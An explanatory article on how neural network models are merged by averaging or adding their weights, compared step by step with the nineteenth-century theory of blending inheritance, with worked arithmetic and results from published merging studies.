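# Model merging and blending inheritance: what a model made by averaging others takes from its parents

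## What is model merging, and what is blending inheritance?

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one, most simply by averaging the numbers they consist of. Blending inheritance is the theory, widespread in the nineteenth century but since abandoned, that a child's traits are the average of its parents' traits. The analogy is exact for the networks' numbers, since each number in an averaged model is the average of the corresponding numbers in its parents. Whether it also holds for the models' behavior (which questions they get right, which requests they refuse, what tone they take) has to be tested by experiment, because a network's behavior does not vary in simple proportion to its numbers.

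### Networks and their weights

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its *weights* are the numbers in that function that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. The weights determine what the network does, so copying them copies the model.

Few people train such a model from scratch. Most start from a *base model*, which a company or laboratory has already trained on a broad body of text, and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples or rewards (such as arithmetic problems or polite refusals). Several teams can fine-tune the same base model separately, producing models with a common ancestor and different skills.

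Fine-tuning can alter every weight in the network, or it can leave the base frozen and train only a small set of added weights, called an *adapter*. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* that LoRA adds the product of two much thinner tables to a large table of weights, and training changes only the thin ones. For example, a square table with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million weights, while two thin tables 16 numbers wide hold about 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, the biologist Gilestro (2026) compares the base to a shared textbook and the adapter to one specialist's margin notes.

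Merging takes two or more trained models, the *parents*, and computes a single *merged model* from their weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) stresses that merging needs no additional training and that the merged model takes no more compute to run than any one of its parents. The simplest version averages the parents' weights at each of billions of positions, so if one parent has 0.2 at some position and the other has 0.6, the merged model has 0.4 there. The positions have to correspond, which is one reason people nearly always merge models that descend from the same base. Adapters can also be merged, by averaging their weights and leaving the base model's weights unchanged.

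The practice is common enough to have its own paperwork. Hugging Face, a company whose public repository passed three million models by 2026, asks uploaders to record how a model relates to earlier ones, and Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation lists "merge" as one of the relations, beside "adapter" and "finetune". A merge names two or more existing models. (Confusingly, the form enters these under "base model", although they are the merge's parents and usually descend from some older base themselves.)

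### Ensembles, distillation and pooled training

There are other ways to get the benefit of several models, and it is easy to mix them up with merging.

An *ensemble* keeps the models separate, runs all of them on every input and averages their outputs, so ten models need ten runs per input. For a language model the output is a set of probabilities for the next word or part of a word. If two models give a word probabilities of 80% and 40%, their ensemble gives it 60%.

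Averaging outputs and averaging weights can give different answers even in a network with only two weights, which multiplies its input by the first and then by the second. Suppose one parent has the weights 1 and 3, and the other has 3 and 1. Given an input of 1, both output 3, and so does their ensemble. Their merge has the weights 2 and 2, so it outputs 4. Although each merged weight is halfway between the parents' weights, the merge's output is outside the range of the parents' outputs. Real networks contain many such multiplications, along with other nonlinear steps, so we can't conclude that a merged model's behavior is the average of its parents' behavior just because its weights are the average of theirs.

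*Distillation* trains a new model (the student) to imitate the outputs of an existing model or an ensemble (the teachers). Like a merged model, the student is a single network that takes little compute to run. But it learns its teachers' behavior from training examples instead of receiving an average of their weights, and its internal layout can differ from theirs.

In *pooled training*, a developer combines the examples for several skills, such as arithmetic and translation, and trains one model on all of them, so there are no parent models to merge. *DivMerge* (Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the usual way to make a model with many skills, and attributes the turn to merging to the growing supply of models that are already fine-tuned. Someone who downloads two such models often has no access to the data they were trained on, and so cannot pool it.

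The natural comparison for a merged model is a single model trained on all its parents' tasks. Hardly anyone had made this comparison for agents trained by reinforcement learning (training on rewards for success) before McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. He trained two specialists from the same 8-billion-parameter base, one on easier and one on harder tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark for AI agents, and merged them. He also trained another model on both sets of tasks at once. The merged models completed as many tasks as the jointly trained model. This is encouraging for merging, but it was an easy test because the two specialists had learned the same kind of work at similar levels of difficulty.

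Lotfi and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with ten adapters for a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, each trained on a cluster of related tasks, and 256 test tasks. An evenly weighted ensemble beat a single adapter trained on all the tasks together. Ensembles also beat merges. Distilling the best ensemble into one model kept much of its performance while requiring only one model run per input, but it took two extra rounds of training. *Routing* performed best. In its simplest form, it keeps the parents separate and sends each input to the one trained for it, though their version could also mix adapters in proportions that changed with the input. Using one fixed average for every input therefore loses something, and the biological theory may help explain what.

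### Blending inheritance

Under exact blending, a child whose parents have the values a and b on some trait has the value (a + b)/2, called the *mid-parent value*. If the parents were 180 and 160 centimeters tall, all their children would be 170 centimeters tall, apart from the effects of nutrition and other circumstances. The parents' separate values are lost in the child and can't be recovered by measuring it, because a child of 170 centimeters could also come from parents of 175 and 165, or from two of 170.

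Darwin, like most of his contemporaries, accepted blending. He recognized its effect early, calling free crossing a "great agent in producing uniformity in any breed" in a manuscript of 1842. The statistician Ronald Fisher gave a short proof of this effect in *The Nature of Inheritance*, the first chapter of his 1930 book.

Let x and y be the amounts by which two parents differ from the population's mean on the heritable part of a trait. Let V be the variance among parents, that is, the average of x² over the population, which is also the average of y². The child differs from the mean by (x + y)/2, and the square of that is (x² + 2xy + y²)/4. Now average over all couples. The terms x² and y² each come to V. The term xy comes to rV, where r is the correlation between mates: 0 if they pair at random, 1 if everyone pairs with an exact equal. The variance among children is therefore

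(V + 2rV + V)/4 = V(1 + r)/2.

When mates' values are uncorrelated, r is 0 and the variance halves each generation. For example, a population in which half the members have the value 0 and half have 8 has a variance of 16. If they mate at random, a quarter of the children are at 0, half at 4 and a quarter at 8, so the variance is 8. It falls to 4 in the next generation, and after ten generations less than a thousandth of the original variance remains. The loss is slower if mates resemble each other, but even at r = 0.5, which makes mates as similar as parent and child usually are, a quarter of the variance disappears each generation. Only a perfect correlation preserves the variance, because both parents of each child then have the same value.

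The same algebra covers merges of more than two models, and a merge can have five or ten parents. If N parents contribute equally and each pair has the correlation r, the variance among their offspring is V(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. For ten uncorrelated parents, that is a tenth of V after a single step. The correlation r rises when people tend to merge similar models, such as one mathematics model with another. A shared base does not by itself make r high, because x and y measure only how the models differ from the average of their group.

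### Jenkin's objection

The best-known argument from blending inheritance against Darwin came from the engineer Fleeming Jenkin in *The Origin of Species*, an 1867 review with the same title as the book it reviewed. Jenkin considered a "sport", a rare individual born with a marked advantage, and wrote that its offspring would be "intermediate between the average individual and the sport".

Put the advantage at 8 and the rest of the population at 0. The sport has nobody of its own kind to mate with, so its children are at 4. They too mate with ordinary individuals, and the grandchildren are at 2, the next generation at 1. Jenkin's own figures halve in the same way. His sport has twice the ordinary chance of surviving, its children one and a half times, its grandchildren one and a quarter, and after that the superiority is an eighth. The number of descendants grows meanwhile, but each has so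 little of the advantage that natural selection has nothing left to favor. (Jenkin's illustration, a shipwrecked white sailor among Black islanders, rests on the racial hierarchy of its day. The arithmetic does not need it.)

Charlesworth and Edwards (2018), in *A century of variance*, credit Jenkin with pointing out that blending destroys variability in general. His passage on sports makes a narrower point, about the loss of one rare advantage in a population that mostly lacks it. The two claims call for different measurements. One can check the loss of a rare advantage by following a single trait down a line of descent, but checking the loss of variability requires measuring a whole population before and after blending.

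Jenkin also saw that his argument would fail if every descendant kept the peculiarity in full, however small its share of the first ancestor's blood. In that case, he conceded, the descendants "will shortly supplant the old species entirely", but he thought this contrary to ordinary experience.

### Particulate inheritance

Gregor Mendel presented his experiments on peas in 1865 and published them in 1866, but biologists took them up only around 1900. The theory that grew out of them, *particulate inheritance*, holds that parents pass on discrete units called genes, and that a child receives each unit whole or not at all. An individual has two genes at each position in its genome, one from each parent, and passes one of the two, chosen at random, to each child.

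Suppose instead that Jenkin's sport owes its advantage to one new gene, and that a single copy gives the full effect. On average, half of its children inherit the gene and have an advantage of 8. The other half have 0, and none has the 4 that blending would give. The table shows the sport's descendants in a population of stable size, where each couple leaves two children and selection has not yet made any difference.

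| Generation | Descendants | Advantage of each under blending | Descendants expected to have the full 8 under particulate inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sport itself | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Children | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Grandchildren | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Great-grandchildren | 8 | 1 | 1 |

In every row the advantage adds up to 8 on either theory, and so the average descendant is the same too. The difference lies in how the total is spread. Under blending it thins into a film that selection cannot act on. Under particulate inheritance one individual, on average, still has all of it, and if that individual leaves slightly more than two children the gene starts to spread. (Chance may still wipe it out early. Jenkin was right about that.)

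A plant can also carry a gene without showing its effect. In Mendel's peas the gene for tallness masks the gene for shortness, so a cross between pure tall and pure short plants gives only tall ones. When those are crossed with each other, about a quarter of the next generation is as short as the short grandparent. Blending could not produce this, because the original shortness would not survive the first cross intact. Darwin knew of such throwbacks, and they bothered him. In a letter of about 1857 he speculated that fertilization might be "a sort of mixture, and not true fusion", but he never developed the idea.

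Particulate inheritance also prevents the steady loss of variety, because mating reshuffles genes without changing their proportions. Chance still reduces variety in a finite population, but Fisher estimated that it takes about 1.4 generations for every individual in the population to halve the variance. For a population of a million, that is 1.4 million generations, compared with one generation under blending.

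### Three tests

Gilestro proposes blending as the null model of merging, the baseline to assume until evidence contradicts it. Testing for departures from blending requires a *trait*, which is any regularity in a model's behavior that can be measured in both the parents and the merged model, such as a skill, a bias, a personality score, or a tendency to refuse. Three tests follow from the theory.

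**Does the merged model sit at the mid-parent value?** If one parent refuses 90% of some set of harmful requests and the other 10%, an even blend should refuse 50%. But a score near the middle is weaker evidence of blending than it looks, because traits can average out this way even when genes pass on whole. *The infinitesimal model* (Barton, Etheridge and Véber, 2017) shows this for traits that depend on many genes whose small effects add up. The children center on the mid-parent value, but siblings differ because they inherit different genes. If the parents' generation has variance V and siblings vary around their family's average with variance V₀, the children's generation has variance V/2 + V₀, where V₀ replaces the variation that averaging removes. Merging doesn't produce this variation between siblings, because averaging the same two sets of weights in the same proportions always gives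 the same model. A score away from the middle doesn't prove that a trait passed on whole, either. *The infinitesimal model with dominance* (Barton, Etheridge and Véber, 2023) shows that when one version of a gene masks another, the family average is no longer a simple function of the parents' values. The midpoint also depends on the scale used. Halfway between 1 and 9 is 5, but halfway between their square roots is 2, which corresponds to 4 on the original scale.

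**Does a trait held by one parent shrink in proportion to that parent's share?** This question puts Jenkin's objection in a measurable form. Averaging the weights of N parents evenly shrinks a change that only one of them has to 1/N of its size, which is called *dilution*. Behavior may weaken by more or less than that. In the two-weight network from earlier, a parent with weights 2 and 2 turns an input of 1 into 4, and a parent with weights 0 and 0 turns it into 0. Their merge has weights 1 and 1 and outputs 1, so halving the weights leaves a quarter of the trait. Other networks could keep nearly all of a trait until the parent's share falls to some level, then lose it abruptly. Telling these patterns apart requires measuring the trait at several shares, and a single even merge covers only one.

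**Does variety among models fall with each round of merging?** Testing this requires measuring a population of models rather than one family. The formula V(1 + r)/2 gives the expected variance after each round. Under repeated even averaging, the variance of the weights must follow this formula. The variance of behavioral scores could shrink more slowly or more quickly, and it could shrink for a reason unrelated to blending, because models ruined by merging all score close to zero. A study therefore needs to report the average score alongside the variance.

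## How are models averaged?

Some merging recipes take an even average, which gives each of N parents a share of 1/N. Others give a parent more influence over some weights than over others, or add up the parents' changes without dividing by N. What a parent can pass on depends on the recipe, so any test of blending has to start by identifying the recipe.

### Model soups

Developers usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). They measure each version's accuracy on examples held back from training, keep the best version and throw the rest away. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) proposed averaging the versions instead, and called the result a *model soup*.

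The *uniform soup* averages all of them. If θ₁ to θ_N stand for the complete lists of weights of the N versions, the soup's weights are (θ₁ + … + θ_N)/N. A bad version counts as much as a good one here and can spoil the soup. The *greedy soup* guards against this by choosing its ingredients:

1. Rank the versions by their accuracy on the held-out examples, and start with the best one.
2. Add the next version on the list, average everything now in the soup evenly, and measure the soup's accuracy on the held-out examples.
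3. Keep the newcomer if accuracy did not fall, and otherwise take it out again.
4. Go on to the next version until the list ends.

Since the procedure starts from the best version and never accepts a drop in performance, the soup can't do worse than that version on the held-out examples, though it might on new ones. In biological terms, this is selection followed by blending, because some versions are rejected and the rest are averaged equally. If five versions remain at the end, each has a share of one fifth.

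The main experiment used CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned it 72 times, with randomly chosen settings, on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. They also tested the fine-tuned models on five collections of images that differ from ImageNet's, such as sketches. The greedy soup included 5 of the 72 versions.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Average accuracy on the five other collections (%) |
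|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Best single version | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Second-best version | 79.89 | 43.87 |

On ImageNet, the uniform soup was less accurate than the best of its 72 parents but beat the other 71. Its row is the most informative about inheritance, because the soup's weights were an exact average of its parents' weights, but its accuracy was above their average accuracy (the mid-parent value, extended here from two parents to 72). That average would be only 79.90% even if every parent except the best had equaled the second best.

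Wortsman and colleagues also measured this gap for pairs of versions, as the averaged model's accuracy minus the mean accuracy of the two versions. The gap tended to be larger when fine-tuning had moved the two versions away from the base in less similar directions. It can also be negative. Versions fine-tuned with a high learning rate sometimes made poor averages, so a uniform soup is safe only when all the versions in it are good.

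In a larger experiment, the greedy soup averaged 14 of 58 fine-tuned versions of ViT-G, a Google image model, and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, beating the record at the time of 90.88%. The single version with the best held-out accuracy reached 90.72%. Gains on text were smaller. With BERT, an early Google language model, the greedy soup beat the best single version by 0.7 and 0.5 points on two tasks and equaled it on two others.

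Soups have since become routine. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), describes averaging several fine-tuning runs on one task as a common way for companies to get their best-performing models. Developers also average successive snapshots from a single pretraining run, sometimes instead of lowering the learning rate toward the end. Others average a fine-tuned model with its base to recover general skills that fine-tuning has damaged. One team did this for a language model that had become worse at following instructions after learning to analyze animal sounds. Song and Zheng describe a more elaborate variant, Model Ratatouille, which takes models already fine-tuned on various other tasks, fine-tunes each again on the target task, and averages the results.

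In an ordinary soup, all the parents have learned the same task, so no parent has a skill that the others lack. According to Crisostomi, the open-source community more often merges models fine-tuned for different tasks. The share of each parent matters much more in these merges.

### Unequal shares

A merge can give one parent a larger share than the other, such as 0.7 and 0.3. If the shares sum to one and none is negative, every merged weight still lies between the parents' values.

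Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, let each parent's share differ from weight to weight, because a small change to some weights alters a model's output a great deal, while the same change to others hardly matters. They measure this sensitivity with the Fisher information, named after the same Ronald Fisher who showed that blending halves the variance. To estimate it, they run a parent on examples from its training data, compute how steeply the logarithm of an answer's probability rises or falls as each weight changes, square those slopes and average them.

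Call the result F. For a single weight with the values θ₁ and θ₂ in two equally favored parents, the merged value is

(F₁θ₁ + F₂θ₂)/(F₁ + F₂).

The merged weight θ minimizes F₁(θ − θ₁)² + F₂(θ − θ₂)², the sum of its squared distances from the two parents' weights, each multiplied by that weight's importance. If F₁ and F₂ are equal, the result is the plain average. If one parent has a weight of 0.2 with an F of 9, and the other has 0.6 with an F of 1, the merged weight is (9 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6)/10 = 0.24, where a plain average would give 0.4. Each merged weight is still a blend, but the proportions vary across the network, so a parent can contribute 90% at one position and 10% at the next.

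Matena and Raffel tested this on three text tasks, merging five publicly available BERT models for each. Fisher-weighted averaging beat equal-weight averaging on all three and roughly matched an ensemble of the five. However, whoever merges the models needs suitable examples and has to compute the slopes. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) avoids most of that work by reusing squared slopes that the training software has already accumulated. In a test with models fine-tuned on eight datasets, this substitute produced considerably better merges than the original method, although it could do worse when the parents had not finished training.

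### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, shifted attention from a model's weights to the changes that fine-tuning makes in them. A *task vector* is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base.

It records how far, and in which direction, fine-tuning moved every weight. Anyone who has the task vector can add it back to the base in any amount, using a coefficient λ:

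θ_new = θ_base + λτ.

If a weight is 0.5 in the base and 0.7 after fine-tuning, its entry in the task vector is 0.2. With λ = 1 the new weight is 0.7, which restores the fine-tuned model. With λ = 0.5 it is 0.6, the average of the base and the fine-tuned model. With λ = −1 it is 0.3, as far from the base as the fine-tuned weight but on the opposite side. Blending inheritance has no counterpart to this last operation, because a child who is the average of its parents can't lie outside their range.

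To combine skills, Ilharco and colleagues add several task vectors and multiply the sum by one coefficient, chosen by testing values between 0 and 1 on held-out examples. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, including recognizing car models, handwritten digits, traffic signs and satellite images, which produced one specialist model per task. They then measured each merged model's accuracy on a task as a percentage of that task's specialist's accuracy. Merges of two specialists averaged 98.9%. With all eight task vectors available, the best merged model reached 91.2%, which was 8.2 percentage points below the 99.4% reached by a model fine-tuned on the data for all eight tasks together.

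Subtracting a task vector is meant to remove a behavior. On the same eight tasks, subtraction cut the largest CLIP model's average accuracy from 64.8% to 19.0%. Its accuracy on ImageNet, which served as a check on unrelated abilities, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left average accuracy on the eight tasks at 60.9%, so most of the drop came from the task vector's direction rather than its size.

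In the experiment people usually cite, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI language model, on internet comments with high toxicity scores until 57% of the texts it generated were toxic. They then subtracted this model's task vector from the original GPT-2 Large, and the share of toxic texts fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning the original on non-toxic comments worked less well, with 1.8% of texts toxic and a perplexity of 17.2. Subtraction also had less effect on the smallest GPT-2, where the share of toxic texts fell from 3.7% to 2.5%.

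On the image tasks, subtraction removed less when fine-tuning had improved the model less. Ilharco and colleagues infer that a behavior is harder to subtract if the base model already shows it strongly, because further training on it then gives no clear direction to reverse. If so, the method is weakest on the behaviors one would most want to remove. Others have nonetheless applied the idea to related problems. *Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) lists untruthful answers, social bias and hallucination (invented facts) among the targets.

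### When is a sum an average?

Adding task vectors looks much like averaging models, and people often discuss the two as if they were the same. Whether they are depends on the coefficients. Suppose N parents have the task vectors τ₁ to τ_N, and each gets its own coefficient:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + … + λ_Nτ_N.

Replace each task vector by θᵢ − θ_base and collect the terms. With S for the sum of the coefficients, this becomes

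θ_merged = (1 − S)θ_base + λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N.

If S = 1, the base drops out and the result is a weighted average of the parents, provided no coefficient is negative. Setting every coefficient to 1/N gives the uniform soup. If S is less than 1, the base acts as an additional parent with share 1 − S. If S is more than 1, the base's share is negative and a merged weight can fall outside the range of the parents' weights.

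What a coefficient means therefore depends on the number of parents. Two task vectors at 0.5 each give an even average, while two at 0.3 leave the base with a share of 0.4. Ilharco and colleagues found that values from 0.3 to 0.5 were often close to the best, whatever the number of tasks. But with eight task vectors at 0.3, the coefficients sum to 2.4, which is far from an average. Each parent's change is added at 30% of its size, compared with 12.5% in an even average of eight.

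In *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that the two default coefficients are 1/N, which averages the task vectors, and 1, which adds them at full strength. Searching for better coefficients improved all four merging methods they tested. They then trained the merged model itself on a small amount of data from every task, which raised accuracy by 17.7 points for nine image tasks merged by task arithmetic. They split the resulting change in the weights into a part that new coefficients could have produced and a part that no combination of the task vectors could produce. The first part alone made no difference, so the improvement depended on the second. A study of inheritance should therefore credit the extra accuracy to the further training rather than to the parents.

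Confusing sums with averages can also make a good experiment hard to interpret. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested six merging methods on four base models, using twelve public fine-tuned versions of each. Only task arithmetic gave reliable gains. Its merges of all twelve versions scored about 1 point above the base across 16 benchmarks, although the versions themselves averaged about 1 point below it, which is another clear departure from the mid-parent value. However, the paper's formula sets every coefficient to 1, which makes the merge a sum with S = 12, while in the discussion they explain the method's success by saying that it "effectively averages task vectors". The sum is twelve times the average, so the result is weak evidence about averaging in particular.

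### Three parents and three weights

A small example shows what each operation does to the parents' changes. Three parents, A, B and C, were fine-tuned from the same base, and the table shows how much three of their weights changed.

| Weight | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C | Average | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
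| 3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

At weight 1, only A differs from the base, so the average keeps a third of A's change. With N parents, it would keep exactly 1/N. Jenkin's sport is diluted in the same way, except that mating in pairs takes several generations to do what a single merge with many parents does at once.

The change to weight 2 is the same in all three parents, so the average preserves it in full. This would be true for any number of parents with the same change.

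The parents changed weight 3 in opposite directions. Dilution alone would reduce A's change to 0.2, and B's change takes away another 0.1. The changes only partly cancel because A moved the weight further than B did.

The plain sum keeps all of A's change at weight 1, but it triples the shared change at weight 2, giving a value that no parent has. At weight 3 the changes still partly cancel, leaving 0.3, half of A's change. Multiplying the sum by an intermediate coefficient of 0.5 gives 0.3, 0.45 and 0.15, so half of A's private change survives and the shared change is 50% too large. No single coefficient preserves both, because the correct coefficient is 1 for the private change and 1/3 for the shared one. Selective methods such as TIES and DARE are meant to avoid this problem by discarding some of the changes before combining the rest.

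How much real models share depends on what they learned. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are close to perpendicular, which means that their agreements and disagreements nearly balance across the whole network. Related tasks, such as two sets of digits or two sets of satellite images, overlapped more. Merging unrelated specialists should therefore dilute most of each parent's change.

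The table can't be read as a list of traits, because a single weight takes part in many behaviors, and a behavior such as refusing a request depends on a great many weights. As in the two-weight network, a trait need not shrink in proportion to the weight change that produced it. The merges of CLIP specialists suggest that skills can largely survive merging. The best merge of the eight specialists kept about nine tenths of their accuracy, even though each specialist's change was added at half strength or less if the coefficient was in the usual range.

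Part of that accuracy came from the base model, though, and the merged model inherits from its parents only what fine-tuning added. The largest CLIP model averaged 64.8% on the eight tasks before fine-tuning and 94.0% after it. A merged model that scored 85% would have 90% of the specialists' accuracy but only 69% of the improvement from fine-tuning.

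## Why does the average of two networks work at all?

Two networks can behave identically and still have a worthless average. Take a small network with one input x, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies x by an input weight and then applies the function relu, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The network multiplies each unit's result by an output weight and adds the two. Network A computes

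relu(x) − relu(−x),

which equals x for every x. (If x is 3, the terms are 3 and 0. If x is −3, they are 0 and 3, and the difference is −3.) Network B is the same network with its two hidden units swapped, so it also outputs x.

| Weight | Network A | Network B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, input | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Unit 1, output | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Unit 2, input | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 2, output | −1 | 1 | 0 |

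The merged network outputs 0 for every x. Both parents output x, so blending inheritance would predict that the merged network does too. If we swap B's units back before averaging, B's weights become identical to A's, and the merged network outputs x.

Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change what a network does, as long as each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. This property is called *permutation symmetry*. If W is the table of weights leading into a layer, V the table leading out of it, and P a matrix that reorders the units, then replacing W by PW and V by VPᵀ leaves the network's behavior unchanged (any constants added at the units move with them). A layer of n units has n! orderings, and a network with L such layers has (n!)^L. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) put the number at 10^3498 for a small network with three layers of 512 units,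 compared with about 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

Training from a random start leaves the order of a network's units to chance, so the seventh unit in one network has no particular relation to the seventh unit in another. Averaging their weights therefore mixes unrelated functions.

### The straight line between two models

Most merges avoid this problem, and the usual way to find out whether a given pair will is to look at the models between them. Let θ_A and θ_B be the parents' weights, and move from one to the other by changing every weight gradually:

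θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B, with α going from 0 to 1.

The even average is at α = 1/2. The *loss* is the error score that training is meant to reduce, and the *loss barrier* is the highest loss on the line minus the mean loss of the two parents. If the barrier is close to zero, the models have *linear mode connectivity*, which means that every weighted average of them works about as well as they do. The barrier between networks A and B is large, because both make no errors but their midpoint gives the same output for every input.

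The term comes from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), in which Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of one network on data in different random orders and measured the barrier between the results. Fine-tuning two models from one base is similar, except that the copies usually learn different tasks. Song and Zheng call a shared pretrained start the most important reason language models can be averaged.

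A shared base helps in two ways. Both parents start with their hidden units in the same order, and fine-tuning tends to leave each unit in its role. Fine-tuning also moves the weights only a short distance, which limits the damage averaging can do. Song and Zheng give a bound for two parents:

loss of the average − mean loss of the parents ≤ (K/8) × ‖θ_A − θ_B‖².

Here ‖θ_A − θ_B‖ is the distance between the parents, and K is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change. Halving the distance cuts the largest possible damage to a quarter. The bound describes the worst case, so distant parents can still produce a good average, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

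Parent models normally need to start from the same weights, and those weights must already have learned something. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) took an image model with random weights, trained a separate copy on each of eight tasks, and added the eight task vectors to the shared starting weights. The copies averaged 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks, but the merged model averaged only 5.5%, close to the untrained network's 5.3%. When they repeated the procedure with a pretrained model of the same design, the merged model averaged 71.4%.

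Even then, connectivity isn't guaranteed. Ainsworth and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuned models were not linearly connected, and the poor soups made from versions trained with high learning rates are consistent with that. Low loss is also a modest standard. It is an average over many examples, so it shows that the merged model works but not which parent it resembles.

### Aligning networks that have no common base

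If unrelated networks differ mainly in the order of their units, reordering one of them should make averaging possible. Git Re-Basin does this in three ways. *Activation matching* pairs units that respond alike to the same inputs. *Weight matching* needs no data and pairs units with similar weights:

1. Choose a hidden layer of network B, and leave the order of the other layers alone.
2. Find the order of its units that makes the weights into and out of the layer most similar to A's.
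3. Do the same for the other layers, and keep going round until no order changes.
4. Average the reordered B with A.

Finding the best order for all layers at once is computationally intractable, but this layer-by-layer search usually takes seconds or minutes. The third method searches for the order that gives the averaged network the lowest loss. It worked best but required by far the most computation.

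Ainsworth and colleagues used weight matching to remove the barrier between two image networks that started from different random weights. This required networks with 32 times the usual number of units per layer. On the harder ImageNet benchmark, weight matching cut the barrier by 67%. They also constructed two solutions that no reordering of units could connect, which suggests that connectivity depends on how training finds its solutions and not only on the network's design.

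Alignment gets harder with more parents. Git Re-Basin's procedure for several models aligns each one with the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may be a broken model. The paper instead merges eight models in pairs, then the four results in pairs, then the last two. Crisostomi aligns all the models to a shared arrangement, so no parent has to serve as the reference.

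Transformers, the networks behind language models, can be changed in ways other than reordering without affecting any output. One can multiply certain tables of weights by a matrix and cancel the effect in the next table, or rotate the coordinates in which the layers exchange information. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), Theus and colleagues learned such transformations by reducing the loss of the models on the line between the parents. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), Li and Shen transformed both parents rather than one. For two versions of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, this lowered the barrier from 4.60 to 0.23, while the earlier method lowered it to 0.42. Matching weights alone raised it slightly, to 4.75.

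The table gives the results at the midpoint. Lower perplexity is better.

| Pair of models | Measure | Parents | Plain average | Average after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large (images) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | 85.8 and 83.0 | 0.1 | 74.0 |
| Pythia-1B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 17.7 and 17.6 | 1,760 | 22.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 13.4 and 13.0 | 558 | 15.7 |
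| OLMo-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 10.8 and 11.5 | 30,600 | 51.8 |

This is a large improvement, but the OLMo result shows that alignment doesn't work equally well for every pair. The aligned average also lost more on other abilities than on predicting Wikipedia text. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing scores 50%, a Pythia-1B parent scored 71.0% and the aligned average 56.4%. On science questions, the parent scored 83.9% and the aligned average 64.4%.

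Some of the merged models' success on Wikipedia text probably comes from the training used to choose the transformations, rather than from the parents. Li and Shen chose the transformations by training on text from Wikipedia, and a mix of 90% of one Pythia-6.9B with 10% of the other reached a perplexity of 9.7, better than either parent. The transformations leave the parents' own behavior unchanged, but they can adapt the models in between to that text.

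Sufficiently wide networks may not need alignment. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged unrelated image networks without aligning them, and at 32 times the usual width the average was only 2.7 percentage points less accurate than its parents. To see why, suppose networks A and B each have two spare hidden units with all their weights at 0, and B's working units line up with A's spare ones. Averaging then halves the working weights instead of canceling them. Each parent's signal passes through two halved weights, so the merged network outputs x/4 + x/4 = x/2, which is the parents' output x scaled by half.

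By the same reasoning, a merged network with L layers of weights outputs the sum of its parents' outputs divided by 2^L. An image classifier picks the category with the highest score, so shrinking all scores equally doesn't change its choice. In the experiments, the merged outputs of very wide networks closely matched an ensemble's apart from scale. The effect disappeared when Ito and colleagues trained with a weaker penalty on large weights.

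A follow-up, *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026), reorders units to keep the parents from interfering with each other, whereas Git Re-Basin tries to make them overlap. For one image network at its ordinary width, this raised the average's accuracy from 60.9% to 87.0%, about the same as the parents' 86.7%. Weight matching reached 80.4%.

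The method could also merge parents that had learned different things. Two networks each learned to sort five of ten kinds of image, using the same five output labels. Adding their weights after reordering gave 83.3% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for their ensemble, although these networks were 16 times the usual width. All these tests used small image networks, so merging language models still normally requires a common ancestor.

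### When averaged weights give averaged outputs

With a common base, there is another route from averaged weights to averaged outputs. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on the input x. Near the base weights θ₀, a small change τ has approximately the effect

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀).

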